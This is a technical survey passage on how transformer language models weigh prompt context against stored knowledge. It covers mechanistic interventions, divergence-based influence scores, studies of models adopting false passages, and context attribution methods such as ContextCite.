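# Where a language model computes its use of context: what output changes show and what internal interventions add

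## How a transformer brings context into a prediction

A large language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability that each item in its vocabulary comes next. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that training rewards good predictions but leaves open how the network arrives at them. Their paper is about mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside such networks. One problem in that field concerns context, which is the text in the prompt, apart from the question itself, that the model can use for its prediction, such as a retrieved document or a contract that a user pastes in above a query.

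The model's other source is its parametric knowledge, which is what it can answer from its trained weights without the context. The two sources usually agree, so it is impossible to tell from the answer alone which one produced it. Researchers therefore write prompts in which the two sources conflict. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "The capital of France is London. What is the capital of France?" A model answers "London" if it follows the context and "Paris" if it ignores the context.

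Models give both answers in practice. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on 47,299 prompts of nearly this form, covering 218 countries. On average, the models gave the stored capital about 30 per cent of the time.

### From tokens to a next-token distribution

Before the network does anything, a tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Suppose that each word and each punctuation mark here makes one token. The prompt then has 14 token positions, with "London" at position 6, the second "France" at position 13 and the question mark at position 14. The network computes a prediction at every position, but the one of interest is the last, since the answer begins there. (Experimenters often add a cue such as "A:" so that the city follows at once.)

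GPT-style models have a design known as the decoder-only transformer, a stack of layers that each contain a set of attention heads and a multilayer perceptron, or MLP. The computation starts by looking up a vector for each token. In the version that *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) sets out, a second vector that encodes the token's position joins it by addition; many newer models supply the position inside the attention heads instead. The result is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position, to which every attention head and MLP adds its output:

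vector after a layer = vector before it + outputs of the attention heads + output of the MLP

Models also rescale these vectors at several points, which does not affect the outline. Because components only add to the residual stream, whatever an early layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. Components in different layers, or at different positions, can affect one another only through the residual stream, as *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states in a formal proposition.

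An attention head moves information from one position to another. At each position *i* it computes a query vector, and for every position *j* up to and including *i* it computes a key vector. The dot product of query and key, after scaling and normalisation, gives a weight *a(i, j)*; the weights for a given *i* sum to one. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the head's output as a weighted sum:

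head output at *i* = Σ over *j* ≤ *i* of *a(i, j)* · *x(j)* · *W*

Here *x(j)* is the residual-stream vector at position *j*, and *W* is a matrix, set during training, that determines what the head copies. The queries and keys determine which positions it copies from. If a head at position 14 places a weight of 0.9 on position 6, its output is mostly a transformed copy of the vector at "London". Because *j* ≤ *i*, the first "France", at position 4, cannot receive anything from "London" at position 6.

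An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector there by a first matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each resulting number to get the neuron activations, multiplies these by a second matrix, and adds the result back. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation of this step as a memory lookup, in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern and the matching row of the second matrix is what the neuron contributes when that pattern is present. This interpretation makes MLPs a natural place to look for stored facts, such as the link between France and Paris.

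After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the final vector at position 14 into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary item. The softmax function exponentiates the logits and divides each exponential by their sum to give the next-token distribution. Only differences between logits affect the result. If the logit of "London" exceeds that of "Paris" by 2, then "London" is e², or about 7.4, times as probable, whatever the other scores are. Researchers therefore often use the logit difference, the score of one candidate token minus that of another, to measure which answer is ahead.

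The final vector is a sum, so the logits are too, with one term for each head and MLP at the last position and one for the initial embedding. A head in layer 5 also changes the input to every later layer, so its own term may be small while its influence on the later terms is large. The largest term therefore may not come from the place where the model used the context.

### Where the two answers come from

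If a second prompt differs from the original only in having "Rome" in place of "London", the vectors at positions 1 to 5 are identical in both runs at every layer, because no information flows from later positions to earlier ones. The vectors at position 6 differ from the start. Those at position 14 start out identical, because both prompts end in the same question mark, and no MLP can bring in a difference from another position. So if the model answers "London" to one prompt and "Rome" to the other, attention heads must have carried the name of the city from position 6 to position 14, directly or in stages.

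Because "Paris" appears nowhere in the prompt, the weights have to supply it. The answer still depends on attention. The last position holds a question mark, so some head has to bring in the fact that the question is about France before the network can produce the name of its capital. A head that moves information from "France" in the question to the end of the prompt is therefore not evidence that the model used the context, even though that information comes from the prompt.

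The answer "London" also does not show by itself that the context overrode a stored answer, because the model may not have had one. Fouilhé and colleagues checked this by asking for the same facts without the false statement. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters named the right capital at least 85 per cent of the time, so the false statements did conflict with stored answers. When asked who wrote various books, several smaller models recalled no correct names. They also almost never gave the correct name when the false statement was present, but this was due more to missing knowledge than to the influence of the context.

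None of this determines the layer at which "London" reaches the last position. One head in an early layer could copy it there directly, making the answer available to every later layer. A head in a late layer could do the copying instead. The copying could also take two steps, with an early head moving the city's name to the second "France" and a later head moving it from there to the last position. Or several heads in different layers could each copy it, so that it would still reach the last position if any one of them were removed.

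Real models show more than one of these arrangements. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They stopped the 32-layer model Qwen3.5-9B after successive layers and recorded which value it preferred at each point. Accuracy stayed at chance until they included layer 19, when it jumped. They then restored the full model and switched off the components that direct layer 19 to the right entry. The layer's attention to that entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but the model still answered every prompt correctly because attention in later layers recovered the value. In another model, Granite4.0-7B, retrieval depended on two attention layers, 25 and 35.

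Both models are hybrids. In a standard transformer, only the attention heads move information between positions. A hybrid replaces most of its ordinary attention layers with linear-attention layers, which also carry context forward by compressing the preceding text into a fixed-size state that they update token by token. When Zeng and colleagues switched off the earliest of these linear-attention layers in the models they studied, retrieval accuracy dropped to 0.05 or less, even though all the ordinary attention layers were intact. In *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026) trace a growing use of such layer-by-layer mixtures across 59 model releases.

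Minder and colleagues reason that a model that can be instructed to answer from either its stored knowledge or the context must at least extract an answer from each and choose between them. They do not assume that these steps happen in a particular order. A claim that a model "uses the context in layer 16" could refer to extracting the answer from the context or to choosing between the two answers, and these may happen in different places.

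### The network as a causal graph

Every step above is arithmetic on the results of earlier steps. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, describe the research practice that builds on this fact, which is to treat the network's computational graph as a causal graph. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) gives a miniature version with two hidden stages:

*H₁* = *f₁(X)*, *H₂* = *f₂(H₁)*, *Y* = *f₃(H₂)*

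For the France prompt, *X* is the sequence of 14 tokens, the *H*s are the activations (the residual-stream vectors and the outputs of heads and MLPs), and *Y* is the next-token distribution. *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) describes the same structure in the vocabulary of causal mediation analysis. The prompt is the treatment, the output distribution is the outcome, and the internal components are candidate mediators, through which the prompt's effect on the output may pass. A real transformer's graph has far more edges than the miniature, and they run up through the layers and forward through the positions.

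Unlike most causal models in the sciences, this one contains no hidden noise. The prompt and any intervention determine every activation and every probability. Chance enters only when software samples a token from the output distribution or when an experimenter samples prompts from a larger population. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) includes that population in its definition of the causal model, which pairs the network with a distribution of inputs. Under this definition, extending a result from questions about capital cities to legal contracts requires separate evidence.

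An experimenter can intervene on this graph by changing either the prompt or the activations. Changing "London" to "Rome" in the prompt, or removing the first sentence, makes the network recompute everything that depends on the changed text. To intervene on the activations, the experimenter keeps the prompt the same, overwrites a chosen intermediate value during the run, and lets the later layers compute from the new value. Ferrando and colleagues write the result as *f*(*x* | do(*f*ᶜ(*x*) = *h*)), the output on prompt *x* when component *c* has the value *h* instead of its own. In activation patching, the main method of this kind, *h* usually comes from a run on another prompt. On the 14 tokens of the France prompt, a model with 32 layers and 32 heads per layer produces 14,336 head outputs and 448 MLP outputs that an experimenter could overwrite.

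### Three questions and three views

Three questions about context are easy to run together.

To measure how much the context matters in the France prompt, one can compare the probability of "London" with and without the first sentence. The result depends on both the model and the wording, and the wording can have the larger effect. Fouilhé and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B preferred the stored capital in none of their conflict prompts when the question had the form "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:", but in 95 per cent of them when it was rephrased as a sentence to complete, beginning "Of course, the capital of".

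If the statement about France stood among twenty other sentences, a large overall effect would not show which sentence caused it. Context attribution scores each part of the context by how much it caused the response. In the simplest version, which Ferrando and colleagues describe for single tokens, the experimenter removes one piece of the input and records how much the answer's probability drops.

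Explaining where the model uses the context requires naming something inside the graph, such as a layer, a head or a set of them, and preferably the token position as well. The explanation should also include what happens there, since bringing "London" to the last position is a different operation from choosing it over "Paris".

Researchers can study how much of the context a model uses, and which part matters, by changing prompts alone, but where the model uses it is a question about activations. Three views differ on how much this location matters and whether experiments can find it. The first holds that measuring outputs is enough, because people who rely on a model need to know whether its answers follow the text they supplied, regardless of which layer is responsible. The second holds that intervening on activations can find the location, and that it is worth finding because, as Variengien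 and Winsor argue, a trustworthy process and an untrustworthy one can produce the same output. The third draws on the argument about redundant pathways in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and holds that there is often no single location, because several routes through the network can each be enough to produce the answer.

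## Measuring how much context matters from output probabilities

The view that output measures are enough relies on a definition of influence. A contract pasted above a query influenced the answer only if the model would have given its possible answers different probabilities without the contract. If the probabilities would have been the same, any effect the contract had on the activations made no difference to what the user could read. Checking this takes one run with the text and one without it, and no access to the network's internals. The procedure does not depend on the model's architecture, and researchers were using it on language models before transformers became dominant.

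### Early experiments with damaged text

Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, studied an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads one token at a time and carries information forward in a fixed-size state. They trained it normally, altered the text before each target word at test time, and measured the rise in loss, the average negative log-probability of the actual next word. They also reported perplexity, the exponential of the loss.

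The researchers measured how far back the model used text by feeding it only the most recent *n* tokens and increasing *n* from 5 to 1,000. Beyond about 150 tokens of newspaper text, or 250 of Wikipedia, further text improved perplexity by only about 1 per cent, so they gave 200 tokens as a summary figure. The distance varied by word, however. For determiners such as "the", only the last ten tokens mattered, while rare words still benefited from text more than 200 tokens back.

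They then tested word order. Shuffling the words inside a 20-token window raised the loss noticeably only when the window covered the 20 most recent tokens, and shuffling everything more than 50 tokens back had no effect. Replacing those distant words with a random stretch of training text did raise the loss, so it still mattered which words were there, even though their order didn't.

Deleting the nouns, verbs and adjectives from everything more than five tokens back raised perplexity by about 65 per cent. Some of that increase may come from the strangeness of the input rather than the missing information, because text without content words is unlike the model's training data. Khandelwal and colleagues acknowledged this and called their measured losses upper bounds. In *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?*, O'Connor and Andreas (2021) objected to the method because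 a model could extract nothing from distant text and still predict worse once that text became nonsense.

Their remedy was to train a separate model for each manipulation. To find out what nouns contribute, they trained a model whose distant text always consisted of nouns alone, and tested it on text of the same kind, so that no model faced an unfamiliar input. They then computed the share of the distant text's benefit that a manipulation *f* destroys:

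*A(f)* = (loss with manipulated text − loss with intact text) / (loss with no distant text − loss with intact text)

A value of 0 means that the manipulation did not worsen predictions, and a value of 1 means that it worsened them as much as removing the text would. O'Connor and Andreas call the quantity being measured usable information, meaning information that an efficient predictor can extract. For example, a prompt that contains the hash of a password almost determines the password, but no efficient predictor can recover the password from the hash, so that information is not usable.

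They trained GPT-2-style transformers from scratch on 103 million words of Wikipedia and altered a 512-token stretch of the context. For predictions in the 256 tokens just after that stretch, shuffling all its words removed 41 per cent of the usable information, while keeping only its nouns and verbs removed 13 per cent. For the next 256 tokens, the full shuffle removed 84 per cent, so word order did matter at a distance, at least for these transformers. Replacing the 512 tokens with an earlier passage from the same article removed 55 per cent of the information at the nearer range and 69 per cent at the farther one, so topic alone did not account for the benefit of context.

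O'Connor and Andreas also ran the older kind of test, in which a normally trained model is given manipulated text only at test time. Shuffling that kept neighbouring words together did little harm under either method. Deleting whole classes of words did great harm in the older test, even where the retrained models had lost almost nothing. Much of the harm from deletions in the older test therefore came from the text being unfamiliar to the model.

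Retraining, however, measures what a model of a given type could learn to extract from nouns and verbs, while someone relying on a particular model wants to know what that model does with a given document. It also takes a lot of compute. The study required roughly 100 training runs on a small model. Most later work keeps the model fixed and makes gentler changes, removing or replacing whole sentences so that the rest still reads as ordinary text. This makes the input less strange, though a document with a sentence missing from the middle can still be odd.

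### What the current measures compute

Let *p(a | c, q)* be the probability of answer *a* when context *c* precedes question *q*, and *p(a | q)* its probability when the question stands alone. The simplest measure is the log-probability drop, the fall in one chosen response's log-probability when the experimenter removes the context:

drop = log *p(a | c, q)* − log *p(a | q)*

For a response of several tokens, the log-probabilities of the tokens add up. The other common measures compare whole distributions. Write *P* for the distribution over answers with the context, *Q* for the one without it, and *M* for the average of the two:

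total variation = ½ Σ |*P(a)* − *Q(a)*|

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P(a)* log(*P(a)* / *Q(a)*)

JSD(*P*, *Q*) = ½ KL(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ KL(*Q* ‖ *M*)

Total variation is the amount of probability that has moved from some answers to others. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) averages the log-ratio of the two probabilities over the answers the model gives with the context, and has no upper limit. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with their average, *M*. Since *P(a)* can be at most twice *M(a)*, the JSD cannot exceed log 2, which is 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) or one bit. The context attribution method ARC-JSD is named after this divergence, while work on ContextCite, another such method, uses the log-probability drop.

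Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives London a probability of 0.70, Paris 0.20 and all other answers together 0.10 when the context includes the sentence "The capital of France is London". Without that sentence, the probabilities are 0.02, 0.85 and 0.13. Removing the sentence lowers London's log-probability by log(0.70/0.02), or 3.56 nats. Total variation is half of 0.68 + 0.65 + 0.03, which is 0.68. The average of the two distributions is 0.36, 0.525 and 0.115. Their KL divergences from this average are 0.258 and 0.368 nats, and the JSD is the mean of these, 0.31 nats or 0.45 bits.

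If a fair coin toss decides whether the sentence goes into the prompt, the JSD is the average amount of information an observer who sees only the model's answer gets about the toss. Here it is 0.45 bits. It would be 0 if the sentence had no effect and 1 if the sentence always changed the answer.

Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, extend this idea from one sentence to many. They define a persuasion score for each context and a susceptibility score for each question:

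persuasion: *ψ(c, q)* = KL( *p(A | c, q)* ‖ *p(A | q)* )

susceptibility: *χ(q)* = Σ *p(c)* *ψ(c, q)* = *I(C; A | q)*

Here *I* is mutual information, the number of nats by which knowing the context reduces uncertainty about the answer. The second equation holds only if *p(A | q)* is the answer distribution averaged over all the contexts, which may differ from the distribution the model gives with no context. In the coin example, the two contexts are the sentence and no text, the average is *M*, and the susceptibility of the question equals the JSD.

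A susceptibility score therefore depends on which contexts the experimenter samples. Du and colleagues used 122 relations from a knowledge graph, such as capital and official language. Each relation had 100 entities, half real and half invented, and 600 short contexts. In the open model Pythia-6.9b, real entities were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 relations when the question was open-ended, as expected if the model had stored answers about them. But each entity appeared in only 6 of the 600 contexts, so the score mostly reflects how much statements about other entities affect the model's answer, and only slightly how much statements that contradict the answer do.

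Computing the score takes one run of the model per sampled context. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computing Susceptibility to Context in Language Models*, replaced the sampling with a calculation of how sharply the answer distribution responds to small changes in the question's input vectors. This calculation was 70 times faster than sampling 256 contexts, but it needs gradients computed back through the network, so it loses the advantage of using only the model's outputs. The difference between real and invented entities also disappeared on this measure, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation may be the cause.

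A persuasion score measures how much a context shifts the model's output probabilities, but not whether they shift towards the answer that the context states. Du and colleagues tested whether contexts had higher scores when the model gave the context's answer than when it did not. They found a significant difference for 59 per cent of the open-ended queries and for only 34 per cent of the yes–no queries.

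Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, supply the direction by having the experimenter name a target distribution *σ*, such as one with all its probability on London:

targeted persuasion score = *W*( *p(· | q)*, *σ* ) − *W*( *p(· | c, q)*, *σ* )

*W* is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest weighted total of probability that must move between answers to turn one distribution into another. The experimenter sets the weight of each move. If moves from any other answer to the target have weight 1 and all other moves have weight 0, the score is the rise in the target's probability, here 0.70 − 0.02 = 0.68. Graded weights can account for near misses, such as a film rating that moves from 3 to 7 on a scale from 0 to 9 when the target is 9.

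These measures can differ on which of two contexts matters more. For example, a second sentence, "Paris is no longer the capital of France", could leave London and Paris at 0.05 each and move the remaining 0.90 to other answers.

| Measure, against the run without context | "The capital of France is London" | "Paris is no longer the capital of France" |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability drop for London (nats) | 3.56 | 0.92 |
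| KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) (nats) | 2.17 | 1.65 |
| Total variation | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| JSD (nats) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Targeted persuasion score towards London | 0.68 | 0.03 |

The second sentence moves more probability, so it ranks first by total variation and JSD. The first sentence ranks higher by KL because London's probability rose 35-fold from a very small starting value, and KL has no ceiling on such ratios. The log-probability drop is even more sensitive to them. An answer that climbs from 0.0001 to 0.01 scores 4.6 nats, more than London does here, although the model would still almost never give it. All five measures are valid, but a measure with a target is better for testing whether the document moved the model toward the answer it states, and one without a target is better for testing whether the document had any effect.

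All of these measures detect effects that do not show in the model's top answer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a context that lowers an answer's probability from 95 to 51 per cent but leaves it the most likely answer. Nguyen and colleagues observed such an effect in Qwen-2.5 models. They gave the models ten reviews of a film, nine favourable and one hostile, and asked for a rating, moving the hostile review through all ten positions. The targeted score showed that the hostile review had more influence in first or last place than in the middle, but the models' actual ratings showed no such pattern.

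Both scores are noisy when the two competing answers begin with the same token, because the experiments use only the next token's probability distribution.

### Conflicts between context and parametric knowledge

Many commercial models do not expose their output probabilities, so Fouilhé, Asher and Muller restricted their 31-model study to open-weight models. Studies of commercial systems usually count final answers instead, which is a coarser measurement but covers the models that most people use.

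The largest effects in recent work come from the instructions around the context. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 factual questions, such as who directed a given film, each paired with a one-sentence document stating a wrong answer. In the first regime, the document preceded the question. In the second, the model answered the question first and received the document in the next turn, preceded by the words "New source disagrees". In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the prompt specified which source to trust. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model adopted the document's answer.

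| Model | Document alone | After its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4 | 84.0 | 100 | 6.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1 | 85.1 | 100 | 7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6 | 96.0 | 100 | 11.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7 | 72.5 | 100 | 50.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0 | 53.4 | 100 | 70.8 |

Jeripity Venkata argues that the main predictor of whether the model follows the document is the document's quality in the first regime, the strength of the stored knowledge in the second, and the task in the third. If so, mixing up the regimes would explain why earlier studies seemed to contradict one another.

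The evidence for the third regime is the strongest because only the instruction changed and the document stayed the same. It also fits *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025), which found that repeating the context or asking for a rationale made models rely on the context more. This helped on tasks where the context contained the answer and hurt on tasks that needed stored knowledge.

In the second regime, models were less likely to adopt the document's answer when the subject was well known. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views as a proxy for how often a subject appeared in training data, and found that each one-unit increase in log page views lowered the odds of following the document by 31 to 40 per cent. Llama switched to the document's answer on 85 per cent of the obscure items and 54 per cent of the popular ones. Popularity had only a small effect on Gemini, and the effect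 was no longer statistically significant when the analysis treated evasive replies as a separate outcome. DeepSeek gave neither its own answer nor the document's in a quarter of these conversations, so its low figure in the table does not mean that it kept its own answer in all the other cases.

Popularity may not be the best predictor for every kind of fact. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) used questions chosen to include changeable and disputed facts, and reports that a fact's tendency to change predicted resistance to the context better than its popularity did. Jeripity Venkata tested a related quantity, the number of edits to the subject's Wikidata entry, and found that it predicted nothing, but most of the questions in that test were about films and books, whose directors and authors do not change.

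The evidence for the claim about the first regime is weaker. In Longpre and colleagues (2021), models kept their stored answer about 47 per cent of the time when a passage had one name swapped for another. In Xie and colleagues (2024), models followed fluent counter-evidence about 96 per cent of the time. Jeripity Venkata attributes the difference to how coherent the passages were. The new experiments did not vary coherence, but Fouilhé and colleagues did so by replacing the bare false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens. This raised the rate of context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points.

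They also placed an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false statement and the question, which raised Pythia-2.8B's rate of context answers from 29 to 93 per cent. The same paragraph lowered the rate in many Qwen3 and Ministral models. So, at least in Pythia, unrelated text can have the same effect as a coherent argument.

The phrasing of the false statement can also affect whether it persuades a model. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) phrased each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and tested 18 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. They counted a model as persuaded only if it denied the true fact and affirmed the false claim. Commands ("Remember that London is the capital of France") and sentences worded as if for a small child persuaded models more than average, while reports of someone else's belief ("My brother believes...")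 persuaded them less.

In the same experiments, instruction-tuned models followed the context less than base models did. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite for susceptibility, which rose from 0.34 in the base Llama-2-7B to 0.57 in its chat version. The two results are compatible because the first is based on agreement with a claim about the subject of the question, while susceptibility includes any shift in the answer, mostly in response to statements about something else.

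Lai and Huang (2026), in *FutureBench*, assembled 3,629 questions about dated news events and wrote three passages for each, one supporting the true answer, one supporting a planted false answer and one that left the matter open. They first asked each question with no passage, to distinguish false answers that replaced a correct stored answer from those that filled a gap. On events after the models' training data ended, the models answered at most 10 per cent of the questions correctly without a passage. Given a false passage, they gave its answer in 72 to 94 per cent of cases, even when the prompt allowed them to overrule it. On earlier events, which the models answered correctly far more often without a passage, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer in 43 per cent of cases and o4-mini in 34 per cent.

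Lai and Huang then switched to a prompt that sounds safer, telling the model to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy and to use it as the primary basis for the answer. On the earlier events, adoption of the false answers rose to 75 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 87 per cent for o4-mini. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92 to 62.5 per cent, almost entirely because it declined to answer.

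A further comparison, on 902 of the later events, suggests that the instruction to give the passage priority led o4-mini to adopt more false answers. The adoption rate was 82 per cent without that instruction, 97 per cent with it, and 96 per cent when the prompt also asked the model to check the passage. The prompts differed in other wording too, so the comparison does not completely isolate the effects of the two instructions.

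GPT-5.1 could still give nearly all of the correct answers when prompted differently. Lai and Huang took the 552 questions that it had answered correctly under the first prompt but with the planted answer under the checking prompt. They asked these questions again with the same false passages, but warned the model that the passage might be misleading and told it to put its own knowledge first. It answered 546 of them correctly.

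## Which parts of the context produced a response

Someone who asks a model about a long contract usually wants to know which clause the answer came from. Context attribution methods score parts of the context, usually sentences, which researchers call sources. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two things such a score could mean. Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to produce a statement, while corroborative attribution identifies those that support the statement, whether or not the model relied on them.

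A source can cause a response without supporting it, or the reverse. If a model misreads a sentence and answers wrongly, that sentence caused the answer, but nothing in the context supports it. If the context includes the sentence "The capital of France is Paris", that sentence supports the answer "Paris", but the model would almost certainly have given the same answer without it.

Developers who train models to cite their sources usually check only that the cited passage supports the claim. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) measured how often the claim came from the model's weights instead. They picked a value, such as a year, that appeared in both a model's answer and the retrieved passages, changed it throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original value, they concluded that it had answered from its weights. This happened in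 1.2 per cent of the decidable cases for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest of six open models, and in 15.7 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four largest models, 89 to 100 per cent of these claims still carried a citation.

The rates depend on how far the experimenters moved the dates. For Qwen2.5-14B the rate was 8.5 per cent when they moved a date by 2 to 5 years, 13.3 per cent at 18 to 40 years and 17.6 per cent at 120 to 200 years. Models may therefore have given some of the remembered answers because the date in the passage was not believable.

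Abbas and colleagues also tried a standard support checker, a model trained to classify whether a passage entails a claim. It did no better than chance at separating remembered claims from those that came from the passages. The edited passages contradicted the remembered claims, so the checker failed in this test because it did not detect the contradictions. With unedited passages, even a perfect checker could not tell the two kinds of claim apart, because the passage also supports the remembered claim.

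### Removing one source at a time

The most direct contributive score is leave-one-out, the drop in the response's log-probability from removing one source and keeping the rest of the context. The experimenter holds the original response fixed and recomputes its probability after each removal, so *n* sources take *n* + 1 runs of the model. Some contexts therefore require a lot of computation. The Wikipedia articles that Cohen-Wang and colleagues took from TyDi QA, a question-answering benchmark, have 166 sentences on average and up to 872.

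Removing part of the context can also change the meaning of what remains. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Without the second sentence, "He" refers to John instead of Charlie.

When an experimenter scores one statement from a longer response, the earlier part of the response stays in the prompt and can hide the context's influence. Suppose a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The birth date in the context may get no credit for the second sentence, because the model can work out the age from the first.

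### ContextCite

ContextCite needs fewer runs because it removes many sources at once. For a context with *d* sources, it draws a random mask *v*, a list of *d* ones and zeros in which 1 keeps a source and 0 removes it, with equal probability. The model then computes *f(v)*, the probability of the original response given only the remaining sources. The method repeats this for, say, 32 masks.

Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which makes them awkward to model as a sum of contributions. ContextCite therefore converts each one to a logit-scaled probability:

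*g(v)* = log( *f(v)* / (1 − *f(v)*) )

In the earlier invented example, London's probability was 0.70 with the false sentence and 0.02 without it. On the new scale these become 0.85 and −3.89.

The next step fits a linear surrogate, a simple formula that predicts *g(v)* from the mask:

predicted *g(v)* = *b* + *w₁v₁* + *w₂v₂* + … + *w_d v_d*

LASSO fits *b* and the weights by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to Σ|*wⱼ*|. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. The remaining weights are the attribution scores. Each *wⱼ* estimates how much source *j* raises the logit of the response, averaged over random selections of the other sources.

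Cohen-Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a question about the weather in Antarctica and a context of 98 sentences. They fitted 98 weights to the results of only 32 removals, so without the penalty, infinitely many sets of weights would have matched the data exactly. The method worked because the answer depended mainly on two sentences. The measured values fell into four clusters, according to which of the two were present, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of the effects of removing each one. In theory, the number of removals needed grows in proportion to the number of sources that matter, but only logarithmically with the total number of sources.

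Two tests measure the quality of the scores. The top-*k* log-probability drop removes the *k* highest-scoring sources together and records how far the response's log-probability falls, with a larger drop being better. The linear datamodeling score adds up the scores of the remaining sources for each mask in a fresh random set. It then computes the rank correlation, across masks, between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. A value of 1 means the scores put all the masks in the right order.

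Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran both tests on up to 1,000 examples from each of three benchmarks, two for question answering and one for news summarization. With 32 removals, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out and scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning. Attention weights came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, later repeated the second test on the same benchmarks with Llama-3-8B, and ContextCite scored 0.97, 0.87 and 0.94. Both tests work by removing text, so they show that the scores predict the effects of removal, which is what ContextCite fits them to do.

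### Cheaper leave-one-out scores

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) presents ways to approximate leave-one-out. Its first method reuses attention keys and values stored from the full run, with no loss of accuracy. For example, removing sentence 50 leaves every vector for sentences 1 to 49 unchanged, so their keys and values don't need to be recomputed. This reuse avoids about half the arithmetic and made the computation about 1.6 times faster in practice.

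The other ways to reduce computation rely on regularities that the researchers checked on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from several documents. One method scores whole paragraphs first, then scores sentences only within the best paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and for Llama 3.1 70B the correlation between the two was 0.97. Another method uses a smaller model from the same family to score the large model's response. The large model's scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter model and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter model. A more careful version uses the small model only to discard unpromising sentences and has the large model score the rest.

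Together these shortcuts made attribution more than 300 times faster, so attributing a response was about 30 times faster than generating it. The scores from a small model measure only that model's use of the context. Because the correlations are high, the scores are a good guide to which sentences to check, but confirming that a sentence influenced the large model requires running the large model.

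None of these shortcuts comes with a guarantee. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, provide one, under an assumption about the model. They replace the choice between keeping and removing token *i* with a dial *wᵢ* that runs from 0 (keep) to 1 (remove) and reduces the attention that other positions can pay to the token. The response's log-probability then becomes a smooth function *φ(w)*, which they expand as a Taylor series around the full prompt:

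*φ(w)* = *φ*(0) + first-order terms + second-order terms + …

The first-order terms describe the effect of turning each dial slightly, and one gradient computation gives all of them exactly. There are too many higher-order terms to compute, so the algorithm estimates the ones it needs from sketches. For each sketch, it turns all the dials at once by random amounts and records how the gradient changes. It then computes exact leave-one-out values for the few tokens whose estimates look least reliable.

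The guarantee depends on stability, a condition on how fast the series shrinks. Write *T*⁽ʳ⁾ for the array of all coefficients of order *r*, and measure its size by the square root of the sum of their squares. The function is stable if there is a bound *α* such that, for every *B* > 0 and every order *r* ≥ 1,

size of *T*⁽ʳ⁾ ≤ *α(B)* / *Bʳ*

The theorem requires *α*(4) to be finite, so the bound on the coefficients falls by a factor of four with each order. The algorithm estimates every leave-one-out value to within *ε* · *α*(4), with constant probability, using on the order of √log(1/*ε*) / *ε* evaluations. For *ε* = 0.01, that expression is about 215, whether the prompt has ten thousand tokens or a million. However, the theorem does not specify the constant factor, and each evaluation takes more compute than an ordinary run. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no algorithm with the same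 kind of access can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

Their evidence that real models are stable comes from one small experiment. They gave Llama-3.2-1B twelve short passages, one of which contained the answer. They scored that passage exactly and applied the sketches to the other eleven, keeping the answer passage in place. The estimated coefficients shrank over the four orders they measured. They note that computing every value directly may be faster with only twelve passages. The method also needs gradients and control over attention, so it cannot work from outputs alone.

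### Two sentences that state the same fact

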